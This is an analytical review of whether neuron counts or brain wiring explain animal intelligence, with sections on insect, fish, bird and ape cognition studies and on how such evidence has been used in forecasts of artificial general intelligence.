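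The other two tasks fit less well. Some apes and corvids use a mirror to find a mark on their own bodies, while pigeons do so only after training and then show no further interest in mirrors. Apes, corvids and parrots can follow a hidden object that moves several times out of sight, but ring doves, close relatives of pigeons, lose track of it. These look like differences in ability, not just speed. They might come from having fewer neurons or different circuits, and the behavioural tests cannot show which.

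### Whether insect abilities are too narrow

A defender of neuron counts could accept all the insect results and still argue that they are weak evidence about intelligence. Gogola and colleagues' definition of intelligence requires success in a wide range of environments, but a circuit that only counts to four achieves one goal in one kind of environment. If each ability needed its own small circuit, an animal with thousands of abilities would need many neurons, and its neuron count would be a reasonable measure of its range of abilities.

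Some of the evidence supports this objection. Skorupski and colleagues report that wild bumblebees feeding on flowers with five nectaries usually leave after the fifth, as if counting them. But when researchers made artificial flowers that rewarded only two visits, bumblebees needed over 1,000 trials to learn to leave after two or three. An animal with a general ability to count should have learned this much faster.

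Chittka and his colleagues can reply that a bee does not need a separate circuit for each task, because the same neurons could support many abilities. About 200 types of neuron in the visual system feed into some 200,000 neurons in the mushroom bodies, the parts of an insect's brain most involved in learning. Skorupski and colleagues argue that a bee can learn about any property of an image, such as its number of items or its symmetry, as long as that property produces a recognisable pattern of activity there. Bumblebees have learned to pull strings, roll balls and open boxes for food, none of which they evolved to do.

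This reply is a good argument against the idea that bees have only a set of fixed behaviors. It is less convincing about the range of their abilities, since in almost all the tasks a bee has to learn which sight or movement leads to sugar. Apes and crows have passed tests that involve planning for the next day or following hidden objects, and the bee experiments include nothing equivalent.

Vasas and Chittka argue instead that researchers should not judge how hard a task is by how a person would think it through. That is a fair point, but it applies to every species. If a handful of neurons can pass a test, an ape or a crow that passes it has not shown much intelligence either. The insect results therefore show that some well-known tests are easy, but they do not settle whether a million neurons could support general intelligence.

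### Comparing networks instead of counts

Andrew Barron of Macquarie University, one of the researchers who questioned whether bees can count, reaches a similar view from comparisons between species. In *The Relationship between Cognition and Brain Size or Neuron Number*, Barron and Mourmourakis (2024) accept that species with larger brains or more neurons tend to do better on some tests. But species vary widely around this trend, and the correlations weaken as researchers include more distantly related animals.

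On a simple neuron-count view, correlations should be stronger across distantly related animals, not weaker, because their neuron counts cover a much wider range, which normally makes a real relationship easier to see. Barron and Mourmourakis point to extreme differences between groups in how brain size or neuron number relates to ability. If each group connects its neurons differently, the same number could support different abilities. But the correlations might also weaken because animals with very different bodies and senses are hard to test fairly. Herculano-Houzel's version of the neuron-count view does not apply to bees, because it concerns the cortex or pallium, which insects lack.

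Barron and Mourmourakis propose using network models to work out what a change in structure would do, and then looking for such changes in real brains. Extra neurons could add another layer to a chain of processing, form a pathway alongside the existing ones, or change the pattern of connections. Each of these changes would affect cognition differently, even with the same number of extra neurons.

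The four-neuron counting circuit needs the connections from its memory neurons back to themselves. Without them, it would have the same number of neurons but would lose each item from memory immediately, so it could not count, even with a hundred more brightness neurons. To apply this approach to real animals, researchers need connectomes, maps of how a brain's neurons or regions connect, which are much harder to produce than neuron counts.

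Some wrasses, a family of reef fish, use a simple kind of tool: they carry shellfish in their mouths to a rock or coral and smash them open against it. Estienne, Simion and colleagues (2024) compared three species of wrasse with eight other fish species in *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*. The telencephalon, the front part of the brain that includes the pallium, made up 24 percent of brain mass in wrasses and 15 percent in the others, but it did not hold a significantly larger share of the brain's cells. Much of the extra mass was fibre, including thick tracts linking the pallium to the inferior lobe, a structure that birds and mammals lack. Trout and zebrafish had no such tracts.

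Estienne and colleagues conclude that these connections may have been key to the wrasses' abilities. But their data do not rule out a role for the number of brain cells. The two tool-using species also had the most brain cells of any fish in the study. One of them averaged 185 million, compared with 101 million in trout, whose brains were slightly heavier. Cichlids, another family in the study, have these connections too, but nobody has seen them use tools.

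### Four features shared by clever birds and mammals

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 324 million years ago, and their forebrains have developed along different lines since then. Any feature that evolved separately in the cleverest members of both groups might therefore be something that complex cognition needs. Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2024), in *Why birds are smart*, identify four:

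- a large number of neurons in the associative areas of the pallium
- an area that works like the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of a mammal's brain involved in planning and following rules
- a dense supply of dopamine to the associative areas
- working memory based on brief, changing bursts of activity

In birds, the equivalent of the prefrontal cortex is the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), near the back of the forebrain. Its neurons respond to categories, numbers and abstract rules, as prefrontal neurons do. The two areas develop from different parts of the embryo, so they must have evolved separately. The NCL lacks the layers of a mammal's cortex, which suggests that complex cognition does not depend on layers. Birds have layers and columns in the parts of the pallium that process sensory information, so this arrangement may be especially useful for sensory maps.

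Dopamine is a chemical that carries signals about success and reward. In both groups, the fibres that release it are densest in the prefrontal area. Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose think that dopamine there gives feedback on successful actions and helps the brain select relevant information.

Working memory keeps information available for a few seconds while an animal uses it. Neuroscientists once thought that prefrontal neurons did this by firing steadily. More detailed recordings in monkeys showed that the activity comes in short bursts, with faster rhythms when new information enters memory and slower ones when the brain is controlling what it holds. Güntürkün and his colleagues found similar bursts in the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL) of crows. Crows and monkeys therefore seem to hold information in the same way even though their brains are laid out very differently, which is some of the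 best evidence that the details of a circuit matter.

Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose call their list speculative, and the first feature on it is itself a neuron count. They use this count to explain part of the sixfold gap between ravens and chimpanzees. Crows have about as many associative neurons as a chimpanzee has in its prefrontal cortex. They admit that this comparison is not entirely fair, because mammals also have associative neurons outside the prefrontal cortex.

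Cleverer birds also differ from others most clearly in their neuron count. Pigeons have an NCL too, and even crocodiles have a small one with a dense dopamine supply. Such an area may be necessary for complex cognition but not sufficient, and the number of associative neurons may affect how much an animal can do with it. If so, wiring and neuron number both matter. Differences in wiring between crows and pigeons could still be important, and Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose call for researchers to compare the connectomes of more and less capable species within the same class.

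## Three readings of brain evidence for machine intelligence

Writers on AI have drawn three conclusions from the evidence about neurons and wiring. Some think larger artificial networks should become more capable, as larger brains did. Others treat the brain as proof that a certain amount of computation is enough for intelligence, though a better design might need less. A third group thinks brains are almost no guide to how much computation a machine needs. The dispute is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do most of the mental work a person can.

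### Intelligence grows with hardware

This argument builds on the neuron counts in Herculano-Houzel's *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (2012):

1. The human brain is an enlarged primate brain, with no major new component.
2. People are far more capable than other primates, so enlarging that design produced new abilities.
3. Some artificial networks, like the brain, apply much the same learning method throughout, so engineers can enlarge them too.
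4. Enlarging these networks and training them on enough data should therefore produce new abilities.

Gwern Branwen argued for the last two steps in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, but it could pick up a new task from a few examples. Gwern's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have a design they can enlarge, enlarging it will produce more sophisticated behaviour, because such behaviour is the easiest way for the network to do well on all its training data.

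Gwern's explanation is that a large network contains many smaller models that compete to fit the data. Models that memorise examples learn fastest, and they win if the network is small or the data limited. But no model can memorise every sum on the internet, so with enough data the simplest accurate model is one that does arithmetic. Gwern expects the same to happen with reasoning. A model that guesses characters of text at random needs 8 bits of information to correct each guess, and one that uses letter frequencies needs about 5. People need about 0.7. To get the last of the way down to 0.7, a model would have to keep track of who in a story is alive and what each person intends.

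Gwern compares large neural networks to enlarged primate brains, but almost all his evidence comes from the networks. Neuron counts could not have ruled out any of the ways he says the idea could have failed: the necessary text might not have existed, the networks might have had to be impossibly large, or the design might have stopped improving while its performance was still poor.

Gwern contrasts his view with a weaker hypothesis that he attributes to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The hypothesis is that researchers first have to invent the right components but can then enlarge each one, so a human-level system would be a bigger version of a rat-level one. This fits the comparison between crows and pigeons better than his view does, because it gives both wiring and size a role.

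Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, turned the analogy into a formula in 2022. He proposed that the capability of any sufficiently flexible and efficient network, living or artificial, is proportional to the total computation it uses while learning:

P = C × T

C is the number of operations in each step and T is the number of steps. For a brain, P covers the animal's development, and for an artificial network it is the training compute. On Cannell's assumptions, a person has about 100 times as many synapses as a raven and spends about ten times as long learning, so a person's P is roughly a thousand times larger. He predicted that machines would become about as intelligent as people between 2026 and 2032, and put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 75 percent.

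Cannell compared eight brains or brain regions with nine artificial networks, and found that P put them in roughly the order he expected. This is a weak test because his list runs from a roundworm to a person, whose values of P differ by a factor of about 100 trillion, and almost any measure of size would rank those two correctly. Large-brained animals that seem less capable than people are harder to explain. Pilot whales, for example, have more than twice as many cortical neurons as people, according to one study. Cannell's explanation is that they mature sooner and have less to learn from in their environment. This may be right, but he could have found similar explanations for many other exceptions.

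Cannell also argues that the human brain has no major new component. Its main parts exist in other mammals, and he thinks our ancestors had too little time to evolve a new design. This is a reasonable argument against a new organ of reasoning, but it is less convincing against changes in fine wiring, which counting neurons cannot reveal. He gives culture much of the credit for human success, because language lets each person learn from the experience of many others. If he is right, brain size alone does not explain the gap between people and chimpanzees, although a larger brain may have made language possible.

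In *Neurons And Intelligence*, Scott Alexander (2019) saw no particular reason for engineers to copy the layout of the primate cortex, since birds seem to do as well as primates with the same number of neurons. The evidence supports this conclusion fairly well. From the same comparison, he expected that if machines ever worked as animal brains do, their abilities might grow roughly in line with computing power. This is hard to test without a scale that measures the abilities of both people and crows.

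Alexander thought pilot whales were the main problem for this view. They may be less of a problem than they seemed, because their count of 37 billion neurons came from stereology. If that count is four times too high, as the minke whale's seems to have been, the true number is about 9 billion, well below the human average.

Even a perfect correlation would not explain why more neurons should help. In *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, Alexander asks why someone with 150 billion neurons would be better at solving an IQ puzzle within a minute than someone with 100 billion. He prefers an explanation from research on artificial networks, which often represent several concepts with the same neuron. With more neurons, the concepts overlap less and interfere with each other less. More room to store past puzzles is not a good explanation, since someone who has practised on thousands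 of them can still lose to a gifted beginner.

A friend of Alexander's offers a related explanation. A larger network can represent more functions (rules for turning an input into an answer), and each in more ways, so learning is more likely to find a good one. Both ideas would explain why extra neurons help with unfamiliar problems, but Alexander presents them as speculation. Neither implies that the benefit continues at the same rate as networks grow.

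Gwern has since proposed changing how researchers enlarge networks. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which he began in 2024, he asks why artificial networks are "smart in such stupid ways" compared with brains. He suggests that networks would generalise more as people do if researchers gave them far more parameters than they need to fit their training data and trained them more aggressively. Size would still matter, but mainly relative to the amount of data. Gwern labels his confidence in the idea "unlikely".

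### Brains as a ceiling on what is needed

A small brain that reasons well can also support the opposite expectation, that machines may need surprisingly little computation:

1. An animal with a brain of a given size can do a certain kind of reasoning.
2. That much hardware, organised in the right way, is therefore enough for that kind of reasoning.
3. Evolution is unlikely to have found the most economical design.
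4. A better design could therefore do the same reasoning with less.

If ravens reason as well as chimpanzees, a sixth of a chimpanzee's cortical neurons is enough for the abilities they share. This does not establish how many neurons are enough to write a proof or run a company. Extending the result to general intelligence requires assuming that human abilities differ from ravens' mostly in degree.

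The more developed arguments start from the human brain instead. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is confident for several reasons that someone who knew enough could build a mind as powerful as a person's with fewer operations per second than a brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain can complete only about 100 steps in a row during a quick act of perception. It compensates by doing many things at once. A fast computer can imitate a thousand parallel operations by doing them one after another, but a parallel machine can't in general speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the last. Some tasks should therefore take much less computation on a computer. Neurons are also noisy, so they need extra machinery to do precise work.

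Yudkowsky adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy to compute than physics requires. This is weaker evidence, because a brain could waste energy on every signal and still use few signals to solve a problem. He also argues that general intelligence evolved recently and is unlikely to be close to perfect, which bears more directly on the number of operations.

Yudkowsky wrote the essay as a dialogue and gave a more practical version of the argument to an imagined Hans Moravec, a roboticist who made forecasts from brain estimates in the 1980s. This Moravec says that evolution produced general intelligence without foresight, using one brain's worth of computation, so human engineers with the same amount should be able to work out how to use it. Yudkowsky replies that, by the same reasoning, supercomputers should already have matched the vision and agility of spiders.

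His reply depends on the difference between an amount that is sufficient and an amount that is necessary. For a given set of abilities, let:

- C_brain be the computation that a brain with those abilities uses
- C_min be the least computation that any possible design would need
- C_now be the least that any design people currently know how to build would need

The brain is one possible design, and so is anything people know how to build. Therefore:

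C_min ≤ C_brain and C_min ≤ C_now

Neither inequality determines whether C_now is larger or smaller than C_brain. Engineers who don't know how a crow's brain works might need a thousand times its computation to match it, or only a thousandth if they find a more efficient method. The crow is equally good proof of sufficiency in both cases.

To show that an ability requires a certain amount of computation, a researcher would have to show that every design with less computation fails. Animals cannot provide that evidence, because evolution has tried only some of the possible designs. Discovering the ability in a small-brained animal can lower our upper estimate of the computation required, but it cannot establish the minimum. Even if no animal with fewer than a billion neurons could plan for the next day, a machine might still do so with less computation than a billion neurons perform.

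The ceiling also depends on which computation is counted. A crow hatches with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and then learns for several years. We can't infer how much computation was needed to produce its adult brain from how much is needed to run it for a second. An engineer who has to find a good design by trial and error may have to do some of that earlier computation as well.

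### Brains as a poor guide to machines

Although Yudkowsky thinks a mind could run on less computation than a brain uses, he rejects attempts to forecast AGI from that amount. The two positions are consistent, because the first concerns C_min and the second C_now. His argument against the forecasts is roughly this:

1. The computation needed to build AGI depends on how much its builders know.
2. Brains and machines use computation in very different ways.
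3. A brain's computation therefore shows what evolution's design uses, but not what the first AGI will need.
4. Nobody can work out the date of AGI by asking when computers will match a brain.

His main illustration is energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI should need 20 watts, or that it should have arrived once computers had that much power, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy differently. Yudkowsky argues that they also use computation differently, and that comparing their computation seems more sensible only because people know less about how brains compute.

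The analogy is a good argument against assuming equality with the brain by default. But computation is more closely related to intelligence than energy is, since both brains and chips use energy to compute. Someone who holds the hardware view can therefore accept the point about watts and still expect a rough relation between computation and ability.

Yudkowsky also cites past forecasts. In his account, Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive around 2010, when supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's speed. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but AGI did not follow. Gwern considers Moravec's forecasting a success, because in 1998 Moravec also expected that AI research would have to wait until such power became affordable, with computers costing about $1,000 rivalling a person in the 2020s. The hardware forecasts were good on both accounts, but they left out how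 long people would take to find methods that used the hardware well. This supports Yudkowsky's first premise.

Yudkowsky's essay directly criticised a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. She used several biological comparisons to estimate the computation needed to train a transformative AI system, then asked when developers could afford it, allowing for better algorithms to make training cheaper over time. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) reports that she gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052.

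In the dialogue, an imagined Open Philanthropy asks whether the calculation at least provides a "soft upper bound". Yudkowsky answers that this assumes the imagined network would work at all, which he doubts. The opponent objects that if he thinks the estimate is too high, he should accept it as an upper bound, and if he thinks the method might fail altogether, he can't also be sure that the estimate is too high. Yudkowsky concedes that the objection has some merit. He then separates two claims, that the biological estimate provides very little information about dates and that his own view of AI, which doesn't rely on the estimate, gives him reason to expect earlier ones.

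*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) revisited the dispute with six years of evidence. Cotra had expected better algorithms to make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, but later estimates put the gain at about 200 percent. Computing also grew faster than expected, so effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Over five years, that is a 140,000-fold increase instead of a 600-fold one. With the newer figures, a later version of her model gives AGI in 2030.

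These results partly support each side. The largest error was in estimating how quickly methods would improve, which someone who accepted Yudkowsky's first premise might have expected. But Yudkowsky had expected a new kind of AI to make Cotra's calculations irrelevant, and he doubted that a larger GPT would get far beyond GPT-3. Alexander reports that no such shift had occurred by early 2026 and that progress had mostly followed measurable trends.

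Cotra's biological estimate of how much compute AGI requires is still untested, and the true amount will stay unknown at least until someone builds AGI. The new evidence concerns only how fast effective compute has grown, so a 2030 forecast from the corrected model still assumes that her estimate was about right.

Yudkowsky had himself used brains as evidence about machines in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argued that our hominid ancestors' brains kept growing over millions of years, even though brain tissue takes a lot of energy to maintain. The benefits of each increase must have outweighed the extra energy it required, which suggests that the benefits of greater intelligence did not diminish steeply. This argument is compatible with the 2021 essay because it concerns the value of greater intelligence, not the number of operations a mind needs. But it still applies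 a lesson from evolved brains to machines that work differently, so it is open to a milder form of his own objection. Better wiring may also have made each extra neuron more useful, in which case growth in brain size alone would not show how much size contributed.

### Facts that could separate the readings

The more closely crows and parrots match apes, the lower the ceiling they set on the brain size needed for ape-like intelligence. If they match apes on just a few tasks, we know only that small brains are enough for those tasks. If they match apes on a wide range of tasks, supporters of the hardware view have to explain why chimpanzees gain so little from their extra neurons. Differences in signal speed or wiring might explain it, but then neuron count would be a poor guide to what a larger network could do.

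The hardware view also depends on size causing ability, not just accompanying it. Natural selection for cleverness could have increased the number of neurons and improved their wiring at the same time, and the two effects would be hard to separate by comparing species. People are a useful test because they share one basic design. The slope, or how much ability changes with brain size, matters more in that test than the correlation. But normal differences among people are small compared with the threefold difference between a chimpanzee's brain and ours, so even a well-measured slope might not hold over that range.

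Comparing brains and machines numerically requires a conversion rate between neurons and parameters or FLOP. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (Beren, 2022) counted each neuron as 1,000 parameters, which made the brain's main language areas about as large as the largest language models of the time. At 100 or 10,000 parameters per neuron, the same areas would have been about a tenth or ten times the size of those models. Cannell's formula and any numerical ceiling depend on such a rate, but Gwern's argument does not, because it extrapolates from smaller artificial networks to larger ones. Even an exact rate would not answer Yudkowsky's objection, because an accurate measurement of the brain may not help predict AGI. The brain is already known to use about 20 watts, for example, and that figure does not help.

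## Whether crows and parrots really match apes

The evidence that crows and parrots match apes comes mostly from small experiments, often with ten birds or fewer. Researchers usually compare the birds with apes that someone else tested years earlier. Similar scores may mean that the animals have similar abilities, or only that both found the test easy.

### Reaching around a transparent wall

The best-known match comes from the cylinder task, the self-control test with food in a transparent tube. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) tested five ravens, ten jackdaws (a small kind of crow) and ten New Caledonian crows. Each bird first learned to take food from the ends of an opaque tube, then had ten trials with a transparent one. A bird failed a trial if it touched the front of the tube before going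 round to an end.

The ravens never failed the task. The table compares the three corvids with the best-scoring mammals from an earlier study that used the same task with 36 species.

| Animal | Brain volume (millilitres) | Correct trials |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368 | 100% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
| Orangutan | 377 | 99.1% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97.0% |
| Capuchin monkey | 67 | 95.9% |
| Bonobo | 341 | 95.0% |
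| Coyote | 85 | 95.0% |
| Gorilla | 490 | 94.4% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92.0% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89 | 80.0% |

Jackdaws did slightly better than gorillas, whose brains are 94 times larger. This is good evidence that the task doesn't require a large brain, but weaker evidence that corvids are as intelligent as apes. Ravens and chimpanzees both got perfect scores, so the test can't show which of them could have handled a harder task. Coyotes also tied with bonobos, which makes it hard to treat the scores as a ranking of intelligence.

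The scores also depend heavily on the equipment. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* (Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2018) tested eight pet cats with tubes of different sizes and materials. The cats got 98.75 percent of trials right with a large glass tube, which would put them above bonobos, gorillas and jackdaws, but 73.75 percent with a small plastic one, which would put them below macaques. In follow-up tests they did much worse when the food lay directly behind a transparent barrier than when it was a few centimetres further back. They also did worse when the side openings were small.

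A low score may also reflect inexperience rather than poor self-control. All the corvids that Kabadayi and colleagues tested were used to transparent surfaces. In the earlier study, four of the seven bird species improved over their ten trials, which suggests that they were still learning about the tube.

Parrots show how much the choice of test matters. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (Rössler and Auersperg, 2022) reports that parrots have done poorly on the cylinder task but that several species can wait for better food. Griffin, a grey parrot, learned that tokens stood for pieces of cashew nut. Given a choice between a few pieces now and more later, he usually waited, sometimes for 15 minutes. But other grey parrots waited only two or three seconds in a test where food piled up until the bird started eating.

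Even guppies got 58 percent of trials right on a version of the cylinder task, a score comparable to those of most of the birds and mammals in the earlier study, according to *Fish perform like mammals and birds in inhibitory motor control tasks* (Lucon-Xiccato, Gatto and Bisazza, 2017). In *Bird brains*, a commentary on the corvid results, Chappell (2016) argued that similar results from a wider range of tasks would be more convincing.

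### A test battery made for apes

Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) provided such a range in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. They adapted a set of tests that other researchers had designed to compare apes with children, and gave it to eight hand-raised ravens at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months old. One bird stopped taking part during the second round.

The battery has nine tasks about the physical world and six about other individuals. In one physical task, the experimenter hides food under one of three cups and then switches the cups around. In another, the experimenter shakes one of two cups, and the bird has to find the food by whether that cup rattles. In a social task, the experimenter points to the right cup. The researchers compared the ravens' choices with those of chimpanzees and orangutans in the earlier study.

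Pika and colleagues conclude that ravens did as well as the apes except in spatial skills, but in their detailed results the ravens also did slightly worse at causal reasoning and communication. The ravens did about as well as the apes at comparing quantities and at working out what an experimenter was trying to do, and clearly worse at keeping track of hidden food.

The statistical model's estimates imply that a chimpanzee's odds of choosing correctly on a spatial task were about 4.5 times a raven's, and an orangutan's about 2.5 times. If a raven were right half the time, a chimpanzee would be right about 82 percent of the time and an orangutan about 72 percent. The estimates put both apes ahead in the other four areas too, but by smaller and much less certain margins.

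On the remaining tasks, which included learning from a demonstration and following someone's gaze, Pika and colleagues found no significant difference between ravens and apes. But they tested so few ravens that they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The spatial result is surprising, because wild ravens hide food and find it again. Pika and colleagues suggest the birds may have seen the experimenter as a rival for the food. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and a rival would presumably have distracted the ravens in the other tasks too.

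A larger problem is that the battery doesn't separate apes from monkeys very well. Pika and colleagues cite a study in which long-tailed macaques and olive baboons performed about as well as apes on most of its tasks. So a raven that matches an ape on this battery may be showing no more ability than a monkey would.

Four parrot species have also taken the battery. They performed at chance in all six areas, although a few species did better on individual tasks. Pika and colleagues doubt that parrots are so much less capable than ravens. Unlike the parrots' testers, the two people who tested the ravens had raised their birds by hand. This may well explain part of the difference, but it also means that the battery partly measures how comfortable a bird is with people. The battery supports a broad match with apes only for ravens, and only on non-spatial tasks.

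### Working memory

Researchers can avoid puzzles that suit one species better than another by measuring a more basic ability. Working memory is a good candidate because its capacity correlates with intelligence in people. Balakhonov and Rose (2017), in *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, measured it in two carrion crows, using a task other researchers had designed for macaques.

Each crow saw two to five coloured squares on a screen. The squares disappeared briefly and came back with one colour changed, and the crow had to peck that square. After about ten months of training, the crows did roughly 680 trials a day for ten days. They were right about 95 percent of the time with two squares, 82 percent with three, 76 percent with four and 57 percent with five. Balakhonov and Rose calculated that a crow shown four squares remembered 3.1 of them on average, which is within the range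 for monkeys and people.

The similar methods make this a fairer comparison than most, but it involves only two crows and published data from two macaques. The crows could also look over the squares before pecking, while the macaques had to answer with a single eye movement. Macaques are monkeys, not apes, so the comparison cannot show that crows match apes.

Working memory capacity may also be a poor measure of differences between species. Other studies put the macaque's capacity at only two items, while estimates for bees are about four. That would give bees a better working memory than monkeys, so the figures from different methods probably aren't comparable.

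### Planning and the associative-learning objection

Planning seems closer to what people usually mean by intelligence. Some corvids hide food for later, but this could be an inborn habit. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) therefore taught five ravens to do two things that ravens don't do in the wild, open a box with a stone and trade a bottle cap for food.

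The ravens then had to choose one object from a tray that held the stone or bottle cap and three useless objects. They could use the object they chose only after 15 minutes in some trials and 17 hours in others. Sometimes the tray also held a small piece of food. A random choice would then have been right 20 percent of the time, but the ravens chose the useful object more than 70 percent of the time, according to National Geographic's *We Knew Ravens Are Smart. But Not This Smart* (2017). Scientific American reported that in some cases they did better than apes and four-year-old children had done.

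*What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) argued that the ravens could have done all this without thinking about the future. Associative learning means learning which things and actions lead to rewards. Its simplest form could not explain the results, because the animal learns only from rewards that come immediately after an action. But an object that regularly leads to food can become rewarding in itself, as a click does for an animal that always hears one before it is fed.

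Lind modelled this with two quantities that change after every experience:

Δv = α(u + w′ − v)

Δw = α(u + w′ − w)

Here v is the learned value of doing something with an object, and w is the learned value of the object itself. Whatever comes next has an inborn value u and a learned value w′. The learning rate, α, sets how far each experience moves the old value towards the new one.

In Lind's simulation, the best food was worth 6, the small piece of food was worth 2, and α was 0.2. The first time a raven trades a bottle cap, the sight of the person who takes it gains a value of 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. On the second trade, some of this value passes back to the cap, which gains 0.2 × 1.2, or 0.24. If the cap starts with no value and we ignore the small costs that Lind gave to actions, the cap becomes worth more than the small piece of food after about six trades. The real ravens had 35 training trades,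 enough to bring the cap's value to almost 6. A raven could then choose the cap over the small piece of food because it liked the cap more, without imagining a later trade.

Lind simulated 500 animals. Their choices matched the ravens' quite closely for the bottle cap, but they chose the stone less often than the ravens did. The model also reproduced the ravens' advantage over apes. Kabadayi and Osvath had given their ravens more training than the apes received, and had let them learn beforehand that the other objects were useless. The ravens' higher scores may therefore reflect better preparation.

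In a reply to earlier critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future the animal can't currently perceive, in an area where it has no inborn tendency to do so. Lind points out that the model meets this definition too. The reply therefore supports calling the ravens' behaviour "planning" more than it supports the claim that ravens imagine the future.

A better reply is an experiment in which every tool has been rewarding but only one will be useful next. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, ran one, with a team that included both supporters and critics of animal planning. They published their design in advance. It worked as follows:

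1. The crows learned to get food from three devices, one with a stick, one with a stone and one with a hook.
2. Using only the stick device, they learned a routine. They saw the device for a minute, waited five minutes in another compartment, chose one of five objects, and returned to the device ten minutes later.
3. In the test, they saw either the stone device or the hook device at the start of the routine, and had to choose the right tool for it.

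The crows would have taken the stick if they had simply chosen the object with the best record in this routine. The four crows tested chose correctly on 9, 7, 7 and 3 out of 10 trials, compared with 2 expected by chance. The three successful crows were still above chance when the researchers assumed that the birds had considered only the three tools.

This is the best evidence for planning in these studies, but it comes from very few birds. Five of the nine crows that started the training failed to complete it. Boeckle and colleagues also accept that they can't completely rule out association. A crow that had learned to link each device with its tool might choose correctly just by remembering which device it had seen. They suggest letting a crow watch someone remove or destroy the device before it chooses a tool. A crow that was planning should then stop taking the tool for that device.

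The same doubt applies to apes. *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013) found that chimpanzees and orangutans could choose an object and trade it for food after a long delay, but noted that past rewards might explain the choice. The objection therefore weakens the evidence for both ravens and apes, and does little to show a difference between them.

Tool use is similarly hard to interpret. In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* (2009), Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues gave seven captive crows six tasks that required up to three tools in sequence to get food. Success alone doesn't show that a crow worked out the whole sequence in advance. Researchers often treat using one tool to obtain or make another as a sign of planning, but Wimpenny and colleagues point out that several mental processes could produce the same behaviour.

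### Rating animals by their behaviour in the wild

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to avoid the problems of laboratory tests by asking people to judge natural behaviour. Its *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) compared two pairs of animals, each a monkey and a parrot with similar numbers of neurons in the whole brain. Squirrel monkeys and blue-and-yellow macaws have a little over 3 billion neurons, and owl monkeys and grey parrots have about half as many.

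The researchers collected reports of wild behaviour for each animal and its close relatives and, where they could, removed details that would identify the animal as a bird or a primate. Then 83 people rated how intelligent the behaviour seemed. Seventy-seven were online workers, who rated four kinds of behaviour: tool use, finding their way and choosing shelter, social life, and care of young. The other six were a panel that included the researchers.

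The raters considered tool use the best evidence of intelligence, and they rated the macaw and the squirrel monkey about equally on it. Both scored more than 3.5 points above the other two animals on a ten-point scale. The primates did better on navigation and shelter, and the birds did slightly better on social life. Overall, the two animals with more neurons scored higher, and neither birds nor primates had a consistent advantage.

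AI Impacts calls this weak support for the idea that birds and primates with similar neuron counts have similar abilities. The support may be even weaker than that, because the result depends mostly on tool use. The researchers gave owl monkeys and grey parrots low scores because they found no reports of either using tools in the wild, but grey parrots do use tools in captivity. More raters wouldn't help much, because there would still be only four animals. If two of the four used tools and this had nothing to do with neuron count, there would be a one-in-six chance that they were the two with the most neurons.

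The matching also provides some evidence against the view that only pallial neurons matter. Birds have most of their neurons in the pallium, but primates do not, so each bird had more pallial neurons than the primate it was paired with. If only those neurons mattered, the birds should have done better, but they did not. The survey is too noisy for this to be strong evidence. It also included no crows or apes, so we can learn little from it about whether crows match apes.

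### Macphail's null hypothesis

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail went much further, arguing that there was no good evidence of any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. Species do differ in their test scores, but he attributed this to what he called contextual variables, such as how well an animal can see the test or make the required movements, and how much it cares about the reward. He made an exception for people because of language.

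Macphail's claim is a null hypothesis, which assumes there is no difference until someone shows one. It is hard to reject because the context of the test could explain almost any failure. The cats' scores on different tubes and the parrots' scores on the ape battery show that this is a serious concern. If Macphail is right, crows match apes, but so do pigeons, and we can't learn anything about the value of extra neurons from the match.

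Irene Pepperberg, who spent decades studying grey parrots, answers him in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Pepperberg, 2020). She accepts that many species share basic abilities, such as recognising objects and telling larger amounts from smaller ones, and that tests of these abilities may show few real differences between species. But she argues that harder problems require an animal to decide which of several rules applies, and that species differ in how well they do this.

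Her main example is her parrot Alex, who learned to answer questions in English. When she showed him two objects and asked "What color bigger?" or "What color smaller?", he could name the right colour even if the objects were new to him. If they were the same size, he said "none", a word he had learned in another experiment. He had to compare the two objects and remember which question she had asked. Pigeons and rhesus monkeys tend to learn the size or brightness of a particular object instead of the relation between two objects, although some experiments have found signs that they understand the relation.

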